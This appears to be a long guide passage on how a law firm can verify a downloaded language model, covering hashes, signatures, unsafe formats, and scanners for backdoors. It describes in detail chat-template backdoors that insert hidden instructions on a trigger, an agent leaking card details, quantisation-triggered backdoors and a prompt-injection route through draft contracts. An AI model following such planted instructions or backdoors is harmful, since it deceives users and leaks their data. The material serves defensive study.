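All three attacks fail if the attacker never gets the finished weights or any of the model's output. Query limits are a weaker protection, and how much they help depends on the attack. If the client website allowed each account 200 queries a day, one account would need 500 days to collect the 100,000 outputs used in the search by Zhang and colleagues. Li and colleagues estimate that their attacker could collect about 850 secrets with fewer than 900 queries, which would take less than five days. The firm might notice hundreds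 of similar, oddly structured queries if it kept and read query logs.

The firm could also keep two versions of its model. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) mentions a system like this, in which access control routes each query to either a private or a sanitised adapter. Staff would use an adapter trained on real contracts, while clients could reach only one trained on material the firm would be willing to publish. The private adapter would still contain whatever it had memorised, so the firm would have to guard that file as carefully as it guards the contracts.

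Restricting the private version to staff does not cut off outsiders completely. An opposing party could put an extraction instruction in a draft contract, hoping the answer ends up in the firm's reply. None of these studies tested that route. A lawyer would probably notice someone else's contract in the middle of a letter, but a single account number would be harder to spot.

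## What hashes and signatures prove about a model file

It is easier for the law firm to check that the files on its server are the ones the publisher released than to check that the model is safe. A hash check confirms the match almost with certainty, and a signature also proves who released the files. Neither helps if the publisher's own model has a backdoor, and the firm can lose the protection by changing the model after the check.

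### How a hash check works

SHA-256, a common hash function for model files, produces a value of 256 bits whatever the size of the file. It starts from a fixed value $h_0$, reads the file in blocks of 64 bytes and updates the value after each block:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the $i$-th block and $f$ is a public function that thoroughly mixes its two inputs. The value after the last block is the hash. A 16-gigabyte file has about 250 million blocks.

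Suppose an intruder flips one bit in the hundred-millionth block. This changes the value computed after that block, so each of the remaining 150 million steps starts from a different value, and about half the bits in the final hash change. There are about $10^{77}$ possible hashes, so an altered file has practically no chance of matching by accident. An attacker who wanted a harmful file with the same hash would have to try about that many candidates, and nobody has published a practical shortcut for SHA-256. With MD5, an older and much weaker function, a dishonest publisher can prepare two different files with the same hash, show one to an auditor and ship the other.

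A small edit changes the hash as completely as a large one, so rewriting seven neurons, as in the Lazarus attack, would cause a mismatch. A harmless download error would too. A mismatch shows that the two files differ but not why, so the firm should discard the file and find out what happened before trying again.

The weak point of a hash check is the hash the firm compares against. If it is on the same page as the model, an intruder who can replace the model can probably replace the hash too. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* describes a July 2026 attack on the model hub Hugging Face, in which an autonomous AI agent got in through a malicious dataset and reached internal data and credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had changed any public model. If the attacker had, a hash taken from the site afterwards might have matched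 the altered file.

The firm should therefore get the expected hash somewhere else, such as the publisher's own website or a record from an earlier download. However, Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a recorded hash shows only that the bytes haven't changed since someone recorded it, not that they were the right bytes to begin with.

### How a signature works

With a signature, the firm no longer needs a trusted source for each hash, but it needs to know whose signature to expect. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered model.

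The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the signing program hashes every file in the package, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest as a whole. It stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's files unchanged. If an attacker altered the tokenizer, it would no longer match its hash in the manifest, and changing that hash would invalidate the signature.

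Publishers can use ordinary long-lived keys with OMS, but they have to guard them for years. Google, which helped develop the software, recommends Sigstore, a free signing service that avoids this. The publisher logs in through an existing account to prove its identity, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties this identity to a new key. The publisher signs the model and throws the key away, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the publisher uploads a proof of the log entry with the model, so users can verify the signature long after the certificate has expired.

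If somebody monitors the log, a publisher can also notice signatures it didn't authorise, for instance when an employee secretly releases a model in the company's name.

To verify a signature, the law firm has to state which identity it expects, because an attacker can sign an altered model under his own name and that signature will be valid. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for a specific IBM email address. For the stranger's legal model, the firm may know only a username. A valid signature would then show that whoever controls that username released the file. This could be useful in a later dispute, but it isn't evidence that the stranger is honest.

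Signing software can itself have flaws. *No, not RSA-2048* describes one that the security company Chainguard found in Sigstore in November 2026. Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key that behaves like zero. Verification multiplies the public key by a number that depends on the signed data, and with this key the product is always zero, so one fixed signature is valid for every file. An attacker who had stolen one login token could keep signing new files forever under an expired certificate. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the flaw. The OMS tool relies on Sigstore's Python library, which needed a fix, so firms that installed the tool before then should update it.

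### How many models have signatures

Adoption of model signing was still patchy in late 2026. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but labels the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) presents signing as already part of Google's model hub Kaggle, but it describes a prototype in which the hub automatically signs each upload with the uploader's identity.

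Elsewhere, a user often has no signature to verify. Many repositories offer only limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from or how it was modified, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or any record of who handled them. GGUF accounts for about 89.5% of quantised models on Hugging Face. If the law firm downloads a 4-bit copy there, it will probably have to rely on hashes.

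Even when a model is signed, the firm should verify the signature itself rather than rely on a "Signed" badge, which an intruder on the site could fake. NVIDIA tells users to download its public certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. It would be safer to download the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep it.

### Why the check must cover the chat template

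In a folder like Qwen's, the chat template is outside the weight files, so an attacker can rewrite it without changing any weight file's hash. A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so one hash covers them. But if the attacker uploaded the file, the hash on the page is the hash of the attacker's version.

Fogel and colleagues tested what an attacker can do by changing only the template. A shorter version of their study, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They added fewer than ten lines to the templates of eighteen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. When the user's latest message contained a certain phrase, the template placed a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt. Otherwise it produced exactly the same prompt as the original template.

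In one test, the instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Each model answered 500 questions under each condition. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template was used with the trigger phrase, while the template or the phrase alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, a clean model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a priest, while the triggered model answered a doctor.

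In another test, the instruction was to include an attacker's web address in the answer. The models did so in 90% of triggered answers when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a comment that readers don't normally see, and 67% when it was encoded. The abstract's figure of over 80% holds only for the first two versions. Without the trigger, no answer contained the address. The attack worked about equally well on the four programs the researchers used to run the models (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), with average differences below 5%.

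A template can also make an agent leak data. Fogel and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model an altered template and had it shop on a mock website. The template was triggered when the card-number and security-code fields appeared at the checkout. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in the other three trials, which never reached the checkout. Seven trials are very few, but larger tests support this result. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% and 69% of triggered runs for two models and 19% for a third. Without the trigger, it succeeded in at most 0.8% of runs.

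Clean weights don't protect against this attack, because it uses the model's normal ability to follow instructions. Retraining the model would not remove the altered lines, and filters on the user's text don't check them. *BadTemplate* (2026), a separate study, used the same method to corrupt classification tasks. Hugging Face's automated scans raised no warning about the models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. When their paper came out, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes software for running local models, had committed to a fix.

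The law firm can protect itself by comparing its template, line by line, with the one the base model's publisher released. The researchers consider this impractical on a large scale because many organisations customise templates for good reasons. That seems too pessimistic for a firm with one model, because someone only has to read the lines that differ. Even a hub could do more than the researchers suggest. In April 2026 Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a small team to review.

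### Code and unsafe file formats

Some packages include Python code because the model's design is too new or unusual for standard software. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library, runs this code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted the repositories that contain code for loading a model.

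| Platform | Share with custom loading code | Number with such code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

All 42 repositories on two much smaller platforms, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, also contained custom code. The researchers identified most repositories with custom code by their tags and file names, so a few may contain code that never runs. The low share on Hugging Face is a little misleading for a firm that wants a language model, because 64.4% of the repositories with custom code there are for text generation, including DeepSeek-R1's.

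Most of this code is probably harmless. One scanning tool found at least one weakness in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but about 78% of its findings concerned a single minor coding habit. The danger is that users get used to turning the setting on, because an attacker can copy a popular model, add a few malicious lines to its code and present the result as an improved version.

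Weight files in the older pickle format are dangerous because opening one runs its instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other Python functions. Earlier work cited by Siddiq and colleagues found pickle-based models in circulation that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the computer. The safetensors format cannot run code. According to the PyTorch Foundation (2026), which took on the project in April, safetensors has become one of the most widely used formats for sharing models.

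A flaw that became public in 2024 also let a malicious chat template run code and take over computers that used llama-cpp-python, a popular package for running GGUF files. The developers fixed the flaw, but the fix doesn't stop templates from inserting hidden instructions.

The firm has to check hashes and signatures before it loads anything, because loading a malicious pickle file runs its code, which may tamper with the checking program. If the publisher put the malicious code there, the file will still pass the check, so the firm also needs to refuse pickle files and custom code from people it doesn't trust.

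### What the checks catch

Suppose the firm has a trustworthy hash and knows whose signature to expect. The results then depend on how the model became compromised.

| Route of compromise | Does the hash match? | Is the publisher's signature valid? | Does the firm notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious publisher trains a backdoor into the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| An honest publisher trains on poisoned data | Yes | Yes | No |
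| Someone alters the file after release | No | No | Yes |

The checks catch only changes made after release. They are still useful against a compromised mirror, a stolen hub account or an intruder on the firm's own server. They can also help when a publisher later makes a package malicious. In the trojan campaign on Hugging Face, the publisher made the chat template malicious after the first upload. A firm that had recorded the first version's hashes and accepted only matching files would have rejected the changed template.

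Tampering inside the publisher's pipeline before signing belongs with the first two rows. Google therefore says its guarantee depends on uncompromised training infrastructure, and it recommends signing the model during training. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so tampering between training and signing would go unnoticed. The law firm would leave a similar gap if it first recorded a hash weeks after the download, because any change in those weeks would become part of the version it treats as correct.

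### When someone else takes over a name

Software often fetches a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account and then upload a different model under the original model's full name.

The takeover is hardest to notice after a publisher has moved its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so software that uses the old name keeps working. If the publisher then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirection stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model without interruption.

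Unit 42 tested this on cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. It registered abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still listed, uploaded models with hidden code, and gained access to the machines that ran them. It also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared.

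A hash recorded from the original model would expose the switch. Unit 42 recommends pinning, which means requesting one exact version of the repository instead of the latest. The version identifier is a hash, so an attacker's new repository could not supply a different model under the same identifier. The firm could also keep its own copy and stop downloading.

Signatures help only if the identity behind them can't pass to someone else. If a hub signs each model with the uploader's account name, as in the Kaggle prototype, and later reassigns that name, the new owner's signatures could look like the old owner's. A hub that signs for its users should therefore never reissue an account name.

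### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

The original publisher's hash and signature don't cover a copy that someone has converted, merged or quantised. Publishers tend to release full-precision weights, and volunteers usually convert them into the GGUF files that most users run. The firm can verify that it has the volunteer's file, but not that the volunteer converted the original faithfully.

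The firm could avoid the volunteer by downloading the signed original and quantising it itself. This doesn't protect it from a publisher who designed the model to change its behaviour when someone quantises it. In the simplest kind of quantisation, software rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step size $s$:

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

Quantisation rounds a model's weights. With a step of 0.1, the weights 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many full-precision models turn into the same quantised model. An attacker can build a harmful model and then adjust its weights until the full-precision version behaves well. If no weight crosses a rounding boundary, quantising that version brings the harmful behaviour back.

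*Mind the Gap* measured this for Llama-3.1-8B and a common 4-bit GGUF format.

| Behaviour | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected vulnerabilities | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention a planted brand name | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original, so auditing that version might make the model more attractive. A single attacked model could also work for nine GGUF formats at once, although this weakened the effect for some of them. The attack still worked for insecure code with two other quantisation methods, HQQ and GPTQ, but hardly worked at all for the brand name.

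The attack also works on tool calls. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) planted backdoors that activate only when the model is quantised and the input contains a trigger. They tested models from two families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The planted actions included calling the wrong tool and adding an attacker's text to a call. At full precision, the models never showed the planted behaviour on triggered test inputs. After quantisation, attack success rates ranged from 76% to 100%, and most were above 94%.

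Those rates are the best results from three quantisation formats for each model and task, so an attacker who cannot predict the victim's format might do worse. The attacker also has to guess the name of a tool on the victim's system, though Liu and Yan argue that companies commonly have similar tools for logging and diagnostics. The law firm's email tool would also be easy to guess.

In one demonstration, two servers loaded byte-for-byte identical files. One ran the model at 16 bits and behaved normally. The other reduced it to 4 bits while loading and made the malicious call in every test. A hash check would have passed on both, because the software changed the weights only after reading the files.

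*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of gap in models built to translate military messages from English to Ukrainian. At full precision the models never confused friend and enemy, but after quantisation one of them swapped the two in up to 85.02% of cases. The messages were synthetic and fairly uniform, which may have made the behaviour easier to plant. The models varied in how much of the behaviour survived a different quantisation method, and the number of bits alone did not predict this.

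The firm should therefore test the model at the precision it will use, and record hashes of that version together with its quantisation settings. *Mind the Gap* also tried adding random noise to the weights before quantising, which pushes some of them across rounding boundaries. With the right amount of noise, the quantised models wrote code about as securely as the original. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model needed about ten times as much noise as Llama-3.1-8B, and that larger amount made Llama noticeably worse. A firm would have to find the right amount by experiment, which is difficult if it doesn't know what the planted behaviour is.

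### Adapters, merged models and changes in memory

Loading an adapter changes the model the firm is running, but the hashes of the base model's files still match. The firm therefore needs a manifest for the exact combination of base model, adapters and adapter strength settings it runs. It should also stop its server from accepting new adapters while running, since a file of a few megabytes could replace the tested and approved behaviour.

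A merged model is harder to check because nobody outside the firm has a hash for it. The firm can verify each component, merge them on a machine it trusts and sign the result. The signature then shows that the file hasn't changed since the merge, but not that the components are safe together. Testing each one separately might miss a behaviour that appears only when they are combined.

Hashes of stored files also don't cover the copy of the weights in the computer's memory. An intruder with administrator access could change that copy while the model runs. The files on disk would still match their hashes, and a restart would erase both the change and the evidence of it. Such an intruder could usually copy the contracts directly, so this attack matters most if he wants the leak to continue after he loses access to the server, or wants the model to write something harmful in the firm's name.

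### Checking again at load time

A check on the day of download becomes less useful over time. OpenSSF recommends verifying the signature each time someone uses a model, including when they upload it to a hub, put it in an application or train it further. The law firm's server could verify every file each time it starts the model and stop if any file doesn't match. Hashing 16 GB takes a modern server seconds to a couple of minutes, depending mostly on disk read speed.

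This would catch an edit to the weights stored on the server, provided the intruder can't also edit the manifest or the checking program. The firm should keep the expected identity and hashes on another machine, or somewhere the model server can read but not write. The program should also load the same copy it checked, because otherwise someone could swap the file after the check and before loading.

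### What hardware attestation adds

An intruder who controls the whole server can make its software report that every check succeeded. Hardware attestation makes this harder. The processor computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software that starts in a protected area of memory. It then signs a statement containing that measurement with a key that ordinary software cannot read. Another machine checks the statement before trusting the server.

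Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes how Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE, applies this to model weights. The weights are encrypted, and the server must ask a separate machine, the key broker, for the decryption key. The broker sends a challenge that works only once, so the server can't replay an old answer. The processor, and the graphics chip where required, sign evidence that includes the challenge and the measurement. The broker releases the key to that particular launch only if everything matches the agreed conditions.

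OPAQUE designed the standard to protect a developer's weights from customers, but the law firm wants to protect itself from tampering. If the firm ran the broker, it could use the same mechanism to release the key to its contracts only to a server with approved software and an approved model. The measurement has to include the weights, or the measured software has to check their hashes before loading them. Otherwise the statement would cover the program but not the model. The protected memory should also make it harder for other software on the server to change the weights while the model runs.

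The evidence for this standard is still limited. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public test suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. Researchers have also demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of hardware. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can produce statements that the broker cannot distinguish from genuine ones.

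Attestation is probably worth the trouble if the firm rents its server from a company whose staff could access the machine. If the server is in the firm's own locked room, checking the files' signatures at each start gives most of the benefit with much less trouble.

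## Testing a model for a backdoor

A matching hash and a valid signature show that the law firm has the stranger's model as he released it. To learn whether he put a backdoor in it, the firm has to examine the model's output, its weights or the activations it computes as it runs. Researchers have found many backdoors this way, almost always in models poisoned for research.

### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

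A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. A backdoored model behaves normally on any question without the trigger, so a good score is almost no evidence about a trigger that the benchmark doesn't contain. If a share $q$ of ordinary prompts contain the trigger, the chance that at least one of $n$ test prompts does is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

For a phrase that occurs in one prompt in a million, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it.

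The models that Zhang and Pei trained to leak user profiles lost less than 1% on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation. The Lazarus edits, which rewrite a few dormant neurons, also had little effect on performance. Zeng and colleagues report that the original Qwen3.6-27B solved 61.7% of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition on a single attempt, while the two edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%.

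A large benchmark might well contain a common trigger such as the word "confidential", but it usually gives the model no email tool, and a program that marks only the answer wouldn't detect an extra tool call. The firm could do better by testing the model with its email tool connected, on a few hundred invented contracts of different lengths and with several dates. This would have a fair chance of catching a trigger that comes up in normal legal work, but it would not catch a phrase known only to the attacker.

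Testing every possible trigger phrase is impractical. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over $10^{22}$ sequences of five tokens. Testing them all at a billion sequences a second would take about a million years.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid this search by extracting the trigger from the model itself. The backdoored models in their study repeated poisoned training examples more accurately than clean examples. Their scanner uses this difference in four steps, which require running the model but not training it.

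The scanner first gives the model the opening markers of its chat format, up to the point where a user's message would begin, and lets it continue. With no message to respond to, the model often reproduces some of its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings, because a single combination would produce too little variety. On average, the true trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

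Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins the ones that overlap. The joined strings from the largest group become the candidates.

The third step scores each candidate $x$ by putting it in front of a few ordinary prompts and measuring three effects:

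$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x)$$

A low total is suspicious. $A(x)$ is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, which measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately. $H(x)$ is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. It falls when a trigger forces one particular response. $D(x)$ is the scaled log-probability that the model still gives to its normal answer, and it falls when the candidate pushes the model towards a different one. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each effect.

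In the last step, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on new prompts. For a backdoor with a fixed output, the prompts are 24 simple questions about facts such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should differ, so a candidate that makes them much more alike is probably a trigger. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, the scanner checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with a known type of vulnerability.

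| Models tested | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that prints a fixed hostile sentence | 41 | 36 |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a code fragment that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities.

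It also flagged the Llama model with the published false trigger rate of 0.858. That figure is almost certainly a misprint, because a rate that high could not have doubled.

In two of the five missed fixed-output cases, the list of recurring fragments did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the hostile sentence above the trigger. One clean model was almost flagged as backdoored because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

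The detection rate of 88% (36 of 41) applies to only one backdoor, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same hostile sentence. Only the model and the training method varied. Half of the training examples for this backdoor contained the trigger, which probably made it easy to memorise. An attacker who slipped 250 documents into a huge pretraining corpus might leave a much fainter trace, and a Lazarus edit may leave none for the first step to extract, since it only changes a few neurons.

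Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour, which is true of the first two steps. But they used different values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$, and different final tests, for the two backdoors. Neither final test checks for an unwanted tool call, so the law firm would have to add a test for that and run it with its email tool described in the prompt. The researchers suggest writing further tests for other behaviours.

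The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers. The study did not cover triggers that depend on context, and an attacker could also train a model to respond only to the exact phrase. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and that it may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which developers use to identify copies of their models. Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that handle images or sound, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

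### Scanners that start from the output

BAIT, an earlier scanner from a team led by Purdue University, searches for the text that a backdoor produces, not for the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT assumes that a backdoored model given a normal prompt followed by the first token of its planted response will tend to write the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token. Most tokens lead to text that depends on the prompt, so BAIT flags the model if one leads to the same text whatever the prompt.

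BAIT did very well in its developers' tests, with an average AUROC of 0.98 on 125 models, against 0.61 for competing methods (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites the same 0.98 for 153 models and six types of attack. BAIT also scored 1.00 on models its developers had not seen, in a round of TrojAI, a research programme on hidden backdoors run by the US intelligence agency IARPA.

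With ICLScan, the tester puts a few examples in the prompt that pair a made-up trigger with the suspected bad behaviour, then checks how readily the model follows the pattern. Backdoored models pick up the new trigger more easily than clean ones. *ICLScan* reports near-perfect detection across a range of models and attacks.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got much lower rates when they ran both scanners on their own fixed-output models.

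| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often chose harmless text that scored higher than the planted response, so it needed another language model to judge which text was suspicious. ICLScan found these backdoors only when the researchers gave it the exact hostile sentence, which a real defender wouldn't have. Small differences in the table mean little, because Microsoft was testing rivals to its own product and BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12. The gap between ICLScan's published results and its results here is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

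A backdoor that leaks data is harder for BAIT to detect than one that outputs a fixed hostile sentence, because most of the leaked output changes with the stolen text. BAIT might still find the part that stays the same, such as the attacker's address. It did not detect Wen and colleagues' length-triggered models, and in some runs it returned an unrelated string.

Detectors that do well in TrojAI may do worse on unreliable backdoors. The organisers normally included a language model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. They also ran the best entry from each of the four leading teams, all with perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, unreliable triggers had made little difference. Twelve models are too few to explain why the two rounds differed.

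Some newer methods look for a clue to the trigger instead of a working trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked phrases about deployment first for the reconstructed hostile-sentence model, whose trigger was a deployment marker. For another model, whose trigger was lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An investigator could start from such a clue and try variations.

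### Comparing the weights with the base model

If the stranger started from Qwen's published model, the firm can download the original and subtract one set of weights from the other. For each neuron $n$, it would compute the size of the change,

$$d_n = \lVert w_n^{\text{new}} - w_n^{\text{base}} \rVert$$

and look for neurons that changed far more than the rest. As ITPro explains, Microsoft expects legitimate training to change weights "broadly and diffusely", whereas an implanted neuron changes by a large amount. Seven heavily rewritten neurons among more than 12,000 should stand out.

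Comparing the model's weights with the base model's takes little compute and is a good test for tampering with a finished model. It is much less useful against a publisher who trained the backdoor in with poisoned examples, because that training probably spreads its changes about as widely as the legal training did. It can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model. The firm also has to know the real base model. If the stranger named the wrong one, nearly all the weights would differ, which would be a reason to reject the model. Rounding in a quantised copy adds small differences everywhere and could hide a subtle edit.

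### AI models as auditors

Microsoft has also proposed using AI agents to inspect weights. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected in the ITPro article that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't prove that a scanner can catch an attacker who tries to evade it.

The first objection holds for the blog post he was discussing, but the paper by Zeng and colleagues does give rates. They asked two AI models to inspect 114 models with Lazarus edits and 103 unedited public ones. The auditor had up to two hours for each model and no clean copy for comparison. It could examine the weights and run the model, then had to judge it tampered with, clean or undetermined.

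| Auditor | Edited models called tampered | Edited models called clean | Clean models called tampered | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

Both auditors rarely flagged a clean model, so a flag from either is worth taking seriously. They were less useful for confirming that a model is clean. GPT-6 Astra never cleared a model and returned no verdict on 99% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 clean models but also 47 edited ones, so about a third of its "clean" verdicts in this test were wrong.

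After studying how the AI models had found the edits, the researchers built a simpler detector that uses five measurements of the weights. One is whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small, and another is whether the neuron pushes the output strongly towards one token. The detector caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

These rates probably overstate how well the detector would do on an unfamiliar attack. All the edited models were variants of three base models, and the researchers split them at random between training and testing, so the detector had trained on models closely related to the ones it was tested on. They acknowledge that it still needs testing on other kinds of edit, so Kirkwood's second objection still applies. Reese and colleagues saw the same weakness throughout TrojAI. Detectors easily became too specialised in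 their training examples, and methods based on weight statistics got much worse as models grew.

### Probes on a model's activations

Probes, which can reveal hidden messages in a model's activations, can also look for signs that a backdoor is active. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic built one for the models from the company's sleeper-agent experiments. They gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is a direction $d$ in the space of activations. For any new prompt with activations $h$, the probe's score is

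$$s = d \cdot h$$

and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. Probes of this kind separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, although the researchers had used no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour to build them.

The probes' success didn't depend much on asking about danger. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Triggered and untriggered prompts differed so much in these models that many directions could separate them. The researchers suggest that this may be a side effect of how they inserted the backdoors.

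Reese and colleagues describe a later test in which researchers trained probes on 40 language models, using examples with and without each trigger. The probes' average AUROC was 0.935. It was 0.998 when the poisoned training data had placed the planted response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. The researchers already knew the triggers, an advantage the law firm would lack.

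A probe can also miss a backdoor completely if it measures the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. Nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French. Probes trained to recognise the language still classified the activations as English through the middle and later layers, even though those activations already carried the signal that caused the switch.

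Anthropic's probe classifies individual prompts, so testing a model with it before the firm starts using the model would reveal a backdoor only if the test prompts happened to include the trigger. The probe could be more useful on the running server, where the firm could use it to score each contract before the model wrote anything and hold back suspicious ones for a person to check. The firm would need to set the alarm threshold using its own documents, so that its staff had time to check every alarm.

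### What a positive result means

Suppose a model hub scans 100,000 models, and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. Nobody knows the real proportion, so this is only an illustration. Assume also that the scanner detects 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored models and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. In general, if $p$ is the share of models with a backdoor, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

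$$\frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}$$

which here is about 8%. The false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate when backdoors are rare.

| Assumed false alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88 | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 88 | 999 | 8% |
| 21% | 88 | about 21,000 | 0.4% |

The 21% in the last row is the approximate upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the false-alarm rate of Microsoft's scanner, which raised no false alarms in a test on 13 clean models. If the true rate were $f$, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-f)^{13}$, which is still 5% when $f$ is about 21%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms. At the Lazarus detector's measured rates, the hub would get 91 correct flags and about 9,670 false ones.

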